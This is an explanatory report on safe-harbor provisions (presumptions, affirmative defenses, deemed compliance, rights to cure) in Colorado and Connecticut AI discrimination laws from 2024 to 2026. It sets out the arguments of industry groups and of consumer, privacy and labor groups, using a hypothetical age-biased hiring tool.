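# Industry groups and consumer advocates on safe harbors in state AI law

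## What AI safe harbors are, and what Colorado and Connecticut proposed

A safe harbor is a legal rule that protects a company from some kind of liability if the company meets stated conditions. Copyright and securities law have had them for decades. Since 2024, legislators in several American states have put them into bills on artificial intelligence, mainly bills about software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, an apartment or medical treatment. Usually, the company must manage the risks of its software according to a published framework, most often the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards. Trade groups argue that safe harbors reward careful companies, while consumer, privacy and labor groups argue that they let careless companies escape liability.

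The phrase covers at least five legal devices, and they do very different things for a company in court.

### The devices, from weakest to strongest

A legislature can give companies a little protection by letting courts consider their precautions as evidence of care. Connecticut did this in 2026 for hiring software. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, in *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), a court or the state's human rights commission may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when deciding a discrimination complaint, including how good and how recent the testing was and what the employer did about the results. The court decides how much weight to give this evidence.

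Under a rebuttable presumption, once a company shows certain facts, the court must start from a conclusion in the company's favor, for instance that it used reasonable care (the caution a sensible company would take in the circumstances, and the usual test of negligence). The other side then has to bring evidence to overcome that conclusion.

A presumption helps a company argue that it did nothing wrong. An affirmative defense defeats a claim even if the company did do something wrong, but the company has to prove every element of the defense.

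Under deemed compliance, the law treats a duty as satisfied once a company has taken listed steps or belongs to a listed class, regardless of contrary evidence. Immunity is stronger because nobody can bring the claim, however the company behaved. Neither Colorado nor Connecticut offered immunity for following a framework.

This ranking is based on what a company gains when a legal protection works, not on how easy the protection is to use. In practice, a presumption that any well-organized company can invoke may be more useful than a defense whose elements are hard to prove.

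### The two frameworks

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (the NIST AI RMF), first published in 2023, is voluntary guidance with four functions: govern (decide who is responsible and under what policies), map (work out where a system operates and whom it could hurt), measure (test for those risks) and manage (act on the results continually). Companies set their own thresholds, such as how large a gap between older and younger applicants is too large. The framework has no passing score, and NIST does not certify companies that follow it.

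ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, includes many of the same practices as parts of a management system: an AI policy, assigned roles, risk and impact assessments, internal audits, and correction of any problems the audits find. Under this standard, a company can hire an outside auditor and obtain a certificate. The certificate covers how the company manages AI, not whether any particular system is fair.

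A statute that protects companies "in compliance with" the NIST framework therefore leaves a court or the attorney general to decide what it means to comply with a set of suggestions.

### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado put most of these devices into one statute, *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (SB 24-205). Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, 2024. Its duties were to begin in February 2026, but the legislature later moved the date to June 30, 2026.

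The act applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, an important decision about a Colorado resident's education, employment, borrowing, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. Both developers (companies that make the systems) and deployers (companies that use them to make decisions about people) had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination." Algorithmic discrimination covered unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment, so a tool could discriminate without anyone intending it. But a company whose tool discriminated had violated this duty only if the company had failed to use reasonable care.

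The presumption came attached to the duty. In a suit by the attorney general, the court would presume reasonable care if the company had complied with its section of the act and with any rules the attorney general had added. For a deployer, that meant:

- running a risk management program;
- assessing each system's impact every year and after any substantial change, and checking yearly that it was not discriminating;
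- telling people before the system helped decide about them;
- giving anyone it turned down the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal;
- publishing a summary of its systems, and reporting any discrimination it discovered to the attorney general within 90 days.

Developers mainly had to give deployers documentation, publish a statement about their systems, and meet a similar 90-day reporting duty. Deployers with fewer than fifty employees could skip the program, the assessments and the public summary if they did not train the system on their own data and met certain other conditions.

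Read literally, the condition for the presumption is circular, because the section a company had to comply with included the duty of reasonable care itself. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act*, a comparison of Colorado's laws by a privacy policy group, treats the presumption as the reward for meeting the act's requirements, which is the reading that gives the presumption an effect.

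A deployer could not earn the presumption just by following the NIST framework. The framework mattered only for the deployer's risk management program, which had to be reasonable given the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent, as well as the company's size, its systems and the sensitivity of its data. A deployer that had an exemplary NIST program but never told applicants about its software would not have had the presumption.

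The affirmative defense was a separate provision in which the frameworks mattered more, and it had two requirements. The company had to discover and cure a violation as a result of feedback it had encouraged from deployers or users, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave, or red teaming), or an internal review. It also had to be "otherwise in compliance with" a recognized framework. A deployer could look to the NIST framework *or* ISO/IEC 42001 for its risk program, but the defense named the NIST framework *and* ISO/IEC 42001, so a company relying on the named documents apparently needed both. It could instead use another recognized framework at least as strict as the act, or one that the attorney general had designated.

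The act put the burden of proving the defense on the company. A company that invokes a presumption ordinarily has to show the facts it rests on, and the attorney general would then have had to overcome the presumption. The act did not define a cure or set a deadline for one, though the attorney general could make rules on both the defense and the presumption.

The act's presumption and defense applied only in suits by the attorney general, who alone could enforce the act. The act created no private right of action, so an injured person could not sue under it. That person could still sue under older discrimination law, but the company could not use the presumption or the defense in that suit.

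The act went further for two industries, deeming companies compliant if they met certain conditions. An insurer was "in full compliance" if it was subject to Colorado's existing insurance rules on algorithms and outside data. As worded, the act required only that the insurer be *subject to* those rules. It treated banks and credit unions similarly if regulators examined them under standards that were at least as strict as the act's and included regular audits for discrimination.

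### An employer's screening tool

Suppose an employer with 400 staff buys software that ranks job applications. The software marks down people who graduated long ago, so it rejects older applicants far more often than younger ones. The employer has its notices, assessments and risk program in order, but it never checked the tool for age bias before using it. The attorney general would call the missing check a failure of reasonable care.

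In one version of events, the employer's own analysts notice the pattern when they compare rejection rates during an internal review. The employer removes the graduation date from the ranking and reconsiders the people it had rejected. It must tell the attorney general about the discrimination within 90 days, so the state will probably learn of it from the employer. If the attorney general sues, the employer can plead the defense. Because an internal review led to the discovery and the cure, the employer only has to prove that it complied with the frameworks. If it does, the state's claim fails, even though the employer was careless at the start.

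Suppose instead that a journalist finds the pattern first and publishes it, and the employer makes the same repair within a week. The employer has probably lost the defense, because its own testing or review didn't discover the violation and a journalist is not obviously a "user" whose feedback it had encouraged. Its lawyers might still have an argument if it opened an internal review the morning after the article and said that the review discovered the violation. The employer keeps the presumption because its paperwork was in order, but the attorney general can counter it by pointing out that nobody tested for age.

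The defense was therefore available only if the company found the fault first, no matter how well it repaired the fault afterward. This gave companies a reason to look for faults early. The rejected applicants could sue for age discrimination under existing law whether or not the company had this defense.

### Connecticut's SB 2 and what replaced it

Connecticut's legislators worked on the same model for two years without enacting it. The state Senate passed a first SB 2 in April 2024, which included a duty of reasonable care and a related presumption, much like Colorado's. The House did not vote on it before the session ended.

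The 2025 bill kept that core. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the committee's text of April 2025. That text would have required reasonable care from October 2026 by developers, deployers and "integrators," companies that build someone else's high-risk system into their own product. Each would have been presumed to have used reasonable care if it met the bill's requirements. As in Colorado, only the attorney general could sue, the presumption and the defense applied only in those suits, and the company had to prove the defense.

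Connecticut's defense was mostly narrower than Colorado's. Colorado accepted a fault found through user feedback, testing or internal review, while Connecticut accepted only one found through red teaming, which the bill described as an adversarial exercise to find a system's potential bad behavior. The employer whose analysts compared rejection rates might well not have qualified, since a routine audit is not very adversarial. Connecticut also set conditions that Colorado did not: the company had to cure the violation within 60 days of discovering it and notify the attorney general, with evidence that it had mitigated any harm.

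Connecticut's proposal gave companies more choice of frameworks than Colorado's. A company could follow the NIST framework alone, ISO/IEC 42001 alone, or any framework that was substantially equivalent to them and as strict, which seems to include one the company wrote itself.

The Connecticut bill also had a right to cure, a period in which a company can fix a violation before the state may sue. For the first year, the attorney general had to offer 60 days whenever a cure was possible, and after that could choose whether to offer it. During that first year, the employer in the journalist's story could have repaired the tool and avoided a suit without any framework. The duty to report was also lighter than Colorado's, applying only when a system had caused discrimination against at least 1,000 consumers. The bill was somewhat stricter for insurers, who counted as compliant only if they maintained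 a written AI program that met the insurance commissioner's requirements.

This bill also passed the Senate. It then failed after Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto it over its effect on innovation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*.

In 2026 Connecticut passed a different bill, SB 5, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), which has no general duty of care for high-risk AI. The committee version (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) included a safe harbor program. It would have protected businesses that use AI from certain claims under the state's data privacy and unfair trade practices laws if they followed guidelines that applicants proposed and the Department of Consumer Protection approved. The Senate removed the safe harbor program by amendment on April 21, the House agreed on May 1, and Lamont signed the bill on May 27 as Public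 Act 26-15.

The remaining provisions were weaker. One is the rule on anti-bias testing as evidence, but the same law bars employers from using the software itself as a defense to a discrimination complaint. The attorney general may also offer 60 days to fix violations of the notice rules on hiring and other employment software, if they occur by the end of 2027. The Senate's amendment added a pilot program, due to run from July 2027 to June 2030, in which up to five independent verification organizations will check AI models against standards for preventing harm. These organizations are private bodies that the state approves to assess AI systems, an idea also at the center of California's SB 813.

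According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, a company can use evidence of that verification only in a private suit over personal injury or property damage, and only for a risk within the verification's approved scope. The company cannot use the evidence if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a required correction. In suits by the state, the evidence is inadmissible and creates no presumption or defense. By contrast, companies could use the protections in Colorado's 2024 law only against the attorney general.

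### Colorado starts again

Colorado's 2024 act never took effect. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), Polis signed SB 26-189 on May 14, 2026, repealing and replacing the act some weeks before its June start date. No court ever applied the presumption or the defense, so nobody knows how a judge would have read "in compliance with" the NIST framework.

The new act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), drops the duty of care, along with the presumption, the defense, the risk programs, and the impact assessments. From January 1, 2027, developers must document their systems for deployers. Deployers must tell people when software will materially influence an important decision and explain an adverse outcome within 30 days. They must also offer correction of wrong data and, where commercially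 reasonable, human review.

A right to cure replaces the old defense. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, the company gets a notice and 60 days to fix it before the state can sue. The attorney general can skip this step for a company that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The cure provision expires on January 1, 2030.

The old defense protected a company that had been careless about discrimination and then caught its own mistake. Losing it mattered less because the new act does not let the attorney general sue for that kind of carelessness. The attorney general can sue over a missing notice, a missing explanation or a refused review. Having a risk management framework does little to answer those claims, and the obvious remedy for a missing notice is to send it. The right to cure allows for that on easier terms than the old defense did, because the company need not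 follow any framework and it does not matter who found the fault. If the journalist's article also reveals that the employer never told applicants about the software, the employer will normally have 60 days to put that right.

Existing discrimination law now governs the bias itself. The new act confirms that developers and deployers can be liable under that law, with fault divided according to their share, and that complying with the act is no defense to a violation of any other law. The Future of Privacy Forum expects such cases to become less predictable for companies, which can no longer cite a list of prescribed steps as proof of reasonable conduct. Companies have lost useful evidence more than legal protection, since the 2024 presumption and defense never applied to discrimination suits under other laws.

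Deemed compliance, the strongest protection in the 2024 act, partly survived. Insurers subject to the state's rules on algorithms still count as compliant in their insurance business, but no longer when they use algorithms on their own job applicants. Banks lost their blanket provision. Instead, a lender that sends the notices required by federal credit law does not have to send separate state notices, as long as the federal notices also contain what Colorado requires.

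## The trade groups' case for framework-based defenses

Colorado's 2024 act required companies to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, but a company cannot tell from that phrase how much testing is enough. It finds out when the attorney general sues and a judge decides, perhaps years after it bought the software. Several trade groups want the law to settle the question in advance by naming a framework and protecting companies that follow it.

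### The argument

The Consumer Technology Association, in *Comments on Rulemaking for The Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), told Colorado's attorney general that vague standards are hardest on young companies with few lawyers. A large bank can pay for advice on what a court will probably call reasonable, but a startup with ten employees may decide not to sell its hiring software in Colorado at all. If the law specifies which steps are enough, the startup can work out what they cost.

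Following a framework costs money, because a company has to list its systems, test them, write up the results and repeat the work every year. Under an ordinary negligence test, a company that has done this can show its records to a court, but it still has to fight the suit, and the judge may decide that it should have done more. A framework-based defense gives the company more certainty in return for its spending.

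Companies that sell the same product in many states also want to run a single risk program. Bethany Abbate of the Software & Information Industry Association made this point to a working group of state legislators in *Testimony of Bethany Abbate* (2025), where she asked states to avoid a patchwork by aligning their laws with existing frameworks, including NIST's.

These reasons don't all support the same rule. A company that wants certainty needs a defense that contrary evidence can't defeat. A rebuttable presumption may be enough for one that only wants protection worth its costs. States can also share a framework without giving anyone a defense. Abbate asked for alignment with NIST but not for a safe harbor.

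### The December 2024 draft

Before the act was due to take effect, a state task force heard proposals for changing it. On December 20, 2024, the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce gave the task force a marked-up version of the statute in *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024).

The enacted text gave a company that complied with it a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. Under the draft, a company that complied "shall be deemed to have used reasonable care." The groups labeled this change "Remove rebuttable presumption," though it made the presumption conclusive. They explained it as a clarification that a company satisfies the duty of care by meeting the statute's requirements. But it would have changed the outcome of some cases, because the attorney general could no longer have used evidence of carelessness to rebut the presumption.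 The groups also wanted to stop the attorney general from adding requirements by rule, which would have limited the required steps to those in the statute.

In the enacted act, the frameworks were only one consideration in judging whether a deployer's risk program was reasonable. Under the draft, high-risk systems that conformed to one of these frameworks, "or parts thereof," would also be presumed to meet "the related requirements" of the deployer's section.

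That sentence is odd because it refers to *systems* that conform, while NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 mostly describe what an organization should do. The wording resembles Article 40 of the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that systems conforming to certain European standards, "or parts thereof," meet that law's requirements. That presumption applies only to the requirements those standards cover. Standards bodies write the European standards to support the law, whereas NIST did not write its framework to match Colorado's act.

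"Or parts thereof" could mean only that a company that follows NIST's advice on assigning responsibility has met the act's duty to assign responsibility. It could also let a company adopt the easy parts of the framework and claim credit for the whole risk program. The word "related" favors the first, harmless reading, but the draft had no method for matching parts of a framework to parts of the statute. The new sentence also left out the enacted act's condition that a framework other than the two named ones be at least as strict as the act itself.

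The groups' third request was a right to cure. The attorney general would have had to send a notice describing the violation and how to fix it, then wait 90 days before suing. Earlier versions of the bill had included this right, and the groups argued that restoring it would encourage compliance instead of punishing companies that tried in good faith to follow a new and technical law. Their version had no expiry date and no exception for companies that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. They proposed no change to the act's affirmative defense except renumbering it.

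The employer whose screening tool marked down older applicants had its notices, assessments and risk program in order, so the draft would have deemed it careful even though nobody had tested the tool for age bias. If the attorney general had instead found a missing notice, the employer would have had 90 days to send it before the state could sue.

The groups put other changes ahead of the frameworks. Mark Champoux presented the draft to the task force on their behalf. *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (Champoux, 2024) lists the right to cure and an end to the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general among its "Key Proposals." The proposal to let a recognized framework satisfy the risk program requirement appears near the end, under "Other Proposals."

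The legislature's later changes roughly followed that order. The 2026 act has a right to cure, though it is shorter and narrower than the groups wanted. It also dropped the reports to the attorney general. The deeming rule and the framework presumption never became law, and the duty of care they would have softened is gone.

### Asking again after the repeal

Two months after Colorado repealed the old presumption and defense, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the attorney general to bring something similar back by rule. In *Pre-Rulemaking Informal Input* (July 13, 2026), the Chamber requested "safe harbors or presumptions of compliance" for businesses that meet comparable requirements elsewhere. It named California's privacy rules on automated decisions, Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, and recognized frameworks such as the NIST AI RMF.

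The Chamber argued mainly that Colorado's definitions are broader than those in California, Connecticut or Europe, so a company operating in several states needs a separate compliance effort for Colorado. It also warned that small businesses might give up AI tools or leave the state.

Some of the examples in the Chamber's request fit Colorado's new act better than others. California's rules and Article 22, like the act, deal with automated decisions about individuals and what those individuals can demand. The NIST framework deals with managing risk, so following it is poor evidence that a company explained a rejection on time.

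The Consumer Technology Association, writing on the same day, asked for "practical safe harbors" but did not name NIST. It proposed that a company complying with "substantially equivalent regulation in another jurisdiction" should count as complying in Colorado. It also asked that the rules not imply any need for an impact assessment, and that the state not be able to use a company's required compliance records to prove liability unless the violation was willful.

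The attorney general's office published proposed rules on August 11. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) contain no safe harbor or presumption for following the NIST framework. They do accept other work in a few narrow places:

- The act's allowance for federal credit notices carries over, provided that they go out within 30 days.
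- A company that checks people's identities by methods standard in its industry "likely satisfies" the rule on identity checks.
- For chatbots, which a separate 2026 law covers, an international standard on age checks counts as a generally accepted method.
- A chatbot company can reuse a report it wrote for another jurisdiction if the report is "reasonably similar in scope and effect," adding whatever is missing.

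The presumptions in the rules do not protect companies. Under one, human review of a decision is presumed "commercially reasonable," and therefore owed to the consumer, when the harm is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) sets out two possible tests for whether software "materially influences" a decision, which determines whether the act applies. Both would presume influence when the decision-maker sees a score or ranking of the person and the decision agrees with it, unless the company shows otherwise.

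The department circulated a revised draft on October 6. Jordan Crenshaw, who had signed the Chamber's July comments, responded on the day of the public hearing. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, acknowledged constructive changes but asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties under them. Failing that, Crenshaw wanted the rules to include a notice-and-cure procedure and the department's policy of lenient early enforcement. According to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, business groups from several industries also pressed the attorney general about the timetable and conflicts with existing laws.

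Colorado does not seem to have issued final rules by late November. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), published on November 20, describes California's rules as finalized and gives January 1, 2027 as Colorado's implementation deadline.

### Groups that asked for something else

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and Workday, supports much of what other trade groups resisted. In September 2024 it told Colorado's task force that it appreciated the act's mandatory risk programs, impact assessments and exclusive enforcement by the attorney general. BSA's *Perspectives on AI Regulation* (2024) listed changes to definitions, incident reports, consumer rights and the division of duties between companies, but no defense or presumption.

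By May 2026 the bill to replace the act had dropped the duty of care. BSA objected to the remaining bill, mainly because of the risk that developers would be liable under discrimination law for their customers' decisions. In *Significant Concerns with Liability Regime and Definitions in SB 189* (2026), BSA spoke well of a duty of care, "especially when paired with a specific list of actions that companies can take." It did not ask for a defense as such. A list of actions that meet the duty could work much like deemed compliance, but BSA did not say whether the attorney general could still argue that a company that took every listed action had been careless. BSA preferred to achieve uniformity through a single national law rather than a shared framework.

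Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group unconnected to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, wanted neither the duties nor a defense to them. In its letter *Implementation and potential modification of SB 24-205* (2025), the group asked Colorado's task force to recommend a delay and narrower policies for particular sectors. The letter is dated December 17, 2025, probably a mistake for 2024, when the task force was meeting. The group argued that civil rights law already applied to algorithms, and that stricter rules for software would give companies a reason to discriminate offline instead.

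The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025), a committee summary of testimony on the 2025 bill, records similar disagreements among industry witnesses. Workday, which sells hiring software, gave the clearest support for the bill's model. It endorsed the duties of care and the rebuttable presumptions attached to them, and said that relying on risk management frameworks promotes consistency. BSA again supported risk programs and impact assessments.

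Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, estimating that compliance would cost about $224 million in Connecticut, and urged legislators to "incentivize developers who comply." The summary does not specify the incentive. The Connecticut Business and Industry Association asked for an exemption for small businesses. The State Privacy and Security Coalition wanted the bill to cover only systems that make decisions without human review.

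Rocco Orlando of Hartford HealthCare, a hospital group, went further than any of the trade groups. He proposed that the bill require health systems to set up a process for listing, monitoring and assessing their AI, and exempt any organization that had one from its other requirements. This safe harbor would have applied regardless of what the process found.

Only some of the industry asked for framework-based protection, and those who did wanted different amounts of it. Workday accepted a presumption that the attorney general could rebut, while the three Colorado groups had tried to replace it.

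### Does naming a framework give certainty?

NIST's framework leaves the important choices to the company. Suppose the employer had followed it, tested its screening tool for bias by race and sex, and written down why it left out age. If a judge deciding whether the employer complied may ask whether leaving out age was sensible, the judge is deciding what reasonable care required, and the employer faces the same uncertainty it would without the defense. If the judge may not ask, the employer has certainty, but that certainty comes from the deeming rule, and any list of steps would have provided it.

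A framework still narrows the dispute. NIST's list of practices gives a court more to go on than the words "reasonable care," and a company with no risk program at all will be easy to spot. ISO/IEC 42001 narrows the dispute further, because a company either has a certificate or does not. The Consumer Technology Association asked for "objective compliance standards," and a credit notice with required contents and a 30-day deadline fits that description much better than the NIST framework does. Where Colorado's proposed rules accept other work, an official can usually check the result.

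The uniformity argument is sound for paperwork. The three Colorado groups had asked the state to accept documents written for other laws if they were "reasonably similar in scope and effect," and the proposed chatbot rules use the same phrase. But sharing a framework would not by itself have made the 2024 and 2025 bills uniform, since Colorado and Connecticut both named NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 but set different conditions for the defense.

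The argument that a defense repays companies for the cost of adopting a framework depends on whether adoption is optional. Colorado's 2024 act required most deployers with fifty or more employees to run a risk program, so the presumption did not reward them for a voluntary step. Developers had no such duty, so the affirmative defense gave them a reason to adopt a framework. The 2026 act requires no company to run a risk program, so a reward for running one makes more sense under it. But the act also drops the duty of care, and protection from suits over missing notices is not much of a reward for managing the risk of discrimination.

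### Does a deemed rule reward extra care?

A rebuttable presumption gives a company some reason to do more than the statute lists, because the attorney general can point to whatever it neglected. If the statute instead deems a company compliant once it completes the list, an employer that has done so gains nothing in a suit by the attorney general from paying to test for age bias as well.

One reply is that legislators should put the test on the list. Colorado's enacted list included a yearly check for discrimination, and if companies would ignore a vague duty, a list they reliably finish may be better. But the list has to be demanding, and the December 2024 draft would have shortened Colorado's by removing the requirements that companies report discrimination they discovered and hear appeals from people they turned down.

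The draft would also have limited developers' duty to known risks, removing reasonably foreseeable ones. The groups called foreseeability vague, which is fair. But under the draft, a developer that never tested its product would have had fewer risks to guard against because it would have known of fewer.

The threat of discrimination suits from rejected applicants would still have given the employer one legal reason to test for age, but a deeming rule would not have strengthened that reason.

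## The consumer, privacy and labor groups' case against them

In 2025 the ACLU of Connecticut and eight other organizations asked legislators to remove "unnecessary and overbroad rebuttable presumptions and affirmative defenses" from SB 2, saying these "allow companies to escape accountability." Two of the nine were labor groups: AFT Connecticut, the state branch of a teachers' union, and the Connecticut AFL-CIO, a federation of unions. The others included Consumer Reports, the Consumer Federation of America, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), which works on civil liberties online, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC).

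The groups called Connecticut's bill "a welcome step" and wanted to keep its notices, impact assessments, explanations and appeals. Their request about presumptions and defenses was part of one item in a list of eleven. They also wanted the state to ban discriminatory systems outright, make companies fix any discrimination they found in their assessments, and let injured people sue.

Thirteen groups had used the same words about Colorado's act in an open letter dated December 10, 2024 (EPIC, *Advocacy groups call on Colorado lawmakers to strengthen the state's AI Act*, 2024). The labor signatories were AFT-Colorado, the Colorado AFL-CIO and Teamsters Local 455. They and the other signatories, including the Consumer Federation of America, asked Colorado to keep the act's broad definition of covered systems and the attorney general's power to make rules. They wanted a ban on selling or using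 discriminatory systems, clearer notices, and assessments that also tested whether a system worked and whether it might break labor or consumer law. They also wanted consumers and local district attorneys to gain the right to sue.

The coalition was more specific in its slides for Colorado's task force, *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*. It again asked to eliminate loopholes but left out the words about presumptions and defenses. It proposed limiting the "right to cure" to inadvertent violations that affected fewer than 100 consumers and could not have been discovered through reasonable diligence. The enacted act had no separate right to cure, so the coalition presumably meant the affirmative defense, which required a cure. If so, it was willing to keep the defense in a much narrower form.

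The employer whose analysts caught their screening tool marking down older applicants could not have used that smaller defense, because a simple check before launch would have found the problem. The defense would have added little under a duty of care, since a company that misses a fault no diligence could find has probably been careful anyway. It would have mattered more under the outright ban the coalition wanted.

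### Following the steps and still discriminating

The employer could have given every notice, completed every assessment and published its summary while its software kept rejecting older people. EPIC (2025), which supported Connecticut's SB 2 overall, objected that companies could avoid liability for discrimination by meeting "largely documentation obligations." It called the presumption a "get-out-of-jail free" card. Consumer Reports (2025) complained that companies would get the presumption "regardless of whether discrimination actually did occur."

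A framework can make this problem worse. Because NIST lets companies set their own thresholds, the employer could measure the gap between older and younger applicants, record it as tolerable, and change nothing. David McGuire of the ACLU of Connecticut raised a similar problem with the bill's impact assessments. He said companies had to complete them but did not have to mitigate the discrimination they found, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's summary of testimony.

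But the attorney general could rebut the presumption, and an assessment that recorded the gap would be good evidence. The presumption was more useful to a company that had looked for bias in the wrong places and found none. EPIC's card would fairly describe the deeming rule that Colorado's trade groups proposed in December 2024, but it overstates what a rebuttable presumption does.

EPIC and Consumer Reports had a more basic objection, to the duty of care itself. Civil rights law generally prohibits discrimination no matter how careful the company was, and they wanted the same rule for software. That rule would make a presumption of reasonable care irrelevant. As a fallback, Consumer Reports asked the legislature to remove the presumption if it kept the duty of care. The group argued that the standard of care should rise as testing for bias becomes simpler and cheaper, and that a fixed list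 of steps would prevent this.

That argument was stronger in Connecticut than in Colorado. Colorado's attorney general could add to the list by rule, while the nine groups were still asking Connecticut legislators to give their state's attorney general power to make rules.

Both organizations also feared that courts would apply the weaker standard to claims under older discrimination laws. But the presumption did not apply to suits under those laws. The Connecticut Trial Lawyers Association supported SB 2 and praised the clause that preserved people's existing rights. A judge might still borrow reasoning from one kind of case for the other, though nothing in the bills called for this.

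### Companies checking their own work

CDT made the most direct attack on a framework defense a year earlier, in its *Testimony of the Center for Democracy & Technology on Senate Bill 2* (2024), which asked Connecticut to delete the defense entirely. CDT said companies could escape liability by adopting "completely untested" risk frameworks or by offering users a token way to send feedback that nobody had to read. It also said courts would struggle to apply frameworks not designed as legal defenses. This was a reasonable worry in February 2024, when NIST's framework was about a year old and ISO/IEC 42001 was even newer.

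CDT also distrusted assessments that companies ran themselves. It said some vendors had published misleading assessments, either by apparently choosing favorable data or by giving an outside reviewer only part of what the reviewer needed. It wanted independent auditors with full access and no financial interest in the result.

For the same reason, CDT opposed letting a company reuse an assessment that was "reasonably similar in scope." Colorado's trade groups later used almost the same phrase for documents written under other laws. CDT pointed out that federal employment rules are stricter. An employer that defends a hiring test with a study of a different job has to show that the two jobs involve substantially the same work.

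The groups' main evidence on letting companies judge themselves came from New York City, which requires employers to commission and publish bias audits of certain hiring software. EPIC told Connecticut's legislators that researchers from Cornell, Data & Society and Consumer Reports had looked at 391 employers and found fewer than 20 had posted the required audits or notices. The researchers partly blamed the law's definitions, which let employers decide whether it covered them. In its *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter* slides, the coalition called this a catch-22 because once a company decides it need not disclose its software, outsiders may never learn enough to challenge the decision.

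Some of those employers may not have used such software. The study is also better evidence about legal definitions than about affirmative defenses. A company can stay silent if it decides a law doesn't apply to it, but it has to prove an affirmative defense to a judge. A company's judgment of its own compliance matters earlier, when it privately concludes that its program is good enough, or when the attorney general is deciding whether to sue and has little to rely on except the company's own documents.

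### One office to bring every case

EPIC argued that companies would bet that they wouldn't get caught, because attorneys general lack the staff to pursue every violation. CDT added that Connecticut's attorney general runs a generalist office, while the state's human rights commission has expertise in discrimination.

A defense can weaken enforcement by making a company less likely to lose a lawsuit and less likely to be sued at all. Suppose a company has a 2 percent chance of being sued, an 80 percent chance of losing if sued, and a $1 million penalty if it loses. Its expected penalty is $16,000. A defense that cuts its chance of losing to 40 percent lowers the expected penalty to $8,000. If a short-staffed attorney general then avoids such cases and the chance of a suit also falls by half, the expected penalty drops to $4,000, which is probably much less than a year of careful testing would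 cost.

This calculation assumes that a careless company can qualify for the defense. If only companies with working programs qualify, the attorney general may spend more time on the rest, and a careless company's expected penalty could rise. So the enforcement argument depends largely on how strict the conditions are.

The groups proposed letting other people sue. In Colorado Public Radio's *As Colorado refines its law on AI discrimination*, Colorado representative Brianna Titone, one of the act's main sponsors, agreed that the law could have more accountability but said its backers had to compromise to pass it over the technology companies' opposition.

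### What the groups called loopholes

EPIC and Consumer Reports mostly used the word "loophole" for gaps in coverage. The bills exempted software meant for a "narrow procedural task," and EPIC warned that a company might describe screening resumes that way. EPIC also used the word for a provision that let a company refuse an appeal by deciding that the appeal was not in the consumer's "best interest." CDT criticized a similar gap in the 2024 bill, which covered only software that was a "controlling factor" in a decision. It said a company could avoid coverage by having a person rubber-stamp the software's result.

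Their requests about the legal protections themselves varied:

| Group and bill | Presumption | Affirmative defense | Right to cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, Connecticut 2024 | Delete | Delete | Delete |
| EPIC, Connecticut 2025 | Delete | No request | Keep for the first year only |
| Consumer Reports, Connecticut 2025 | Delete if the duty of care stays | No request | Delete |
| Consumer Reports, Colorado 2025 | Delete | Listed as easing the burden on business | No request |

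The last row comes from Consumer Reports' *What You Need to Know About Colorado's AI Law*, a one-page document defending the act against industry pressure. Consumer Reports listed the legal defense for companies that find and cure their own violations among the ways the act "minimizes the burdens" on business. It asked legislators to remove the presumption but did not ask them to remove this defense.

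Consumer Reports, which had signed both joint statements, listed the defense in its one-pager as a point in the law's favor. This does not prove that it liked the defense. The same list included the attorney general's exclusive power to enforce the act, yet further down Consumer Reports asked for private suits or more money for the attorney general.

Labor groups had other priorities in their testimony. In 2025 the Connecticut AFL-CIO focused on collective bargaining and training for state employees, while AFT asked for narrower exemptions and a private right of action.

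The clearest labor objection came in 2026, when Rochelle Palache of the union SEIU 32BJ supported Connecticut's SB 5 but asked legislators to close its "safe harbor" loopholes. The Connecticut General Assembly's summary does not identify the provisions she meant. The AFL-CIO's president, Ed Hawthorne, wanted to remove a different kind of loophole, an exception for trade secrets that limits what a company must disclose but gives it no defense in court.

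According to the same summary, the committee's bill offered anti-bias testing as a defense to discrimination claims, "to incentivize responsible behavior." The enacted law treats such testing only as evidence. The Connecticut Business and Industry Association warned employers in *Senate Passes Sweeping AI Mandates* that it "does not eliminate liability."

### Does a cure repair the harm?

The Connecticut General Assembly's General Law Committee answered the complaint about paperwork in its report on the 2025 bill, writing that companies that report a problem and fix it promptly "are not penalized." This simplifies the bill, but a company did have to fix the problem to use the affirmative defense, so one with complete framework documents and an uncorrected fault could not have used it. CDT's criticism of the 2024 draft therefore doesn't apply well to the 2025 bill or to Colorado's act, which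 also required both a cure and compliance with a framework.

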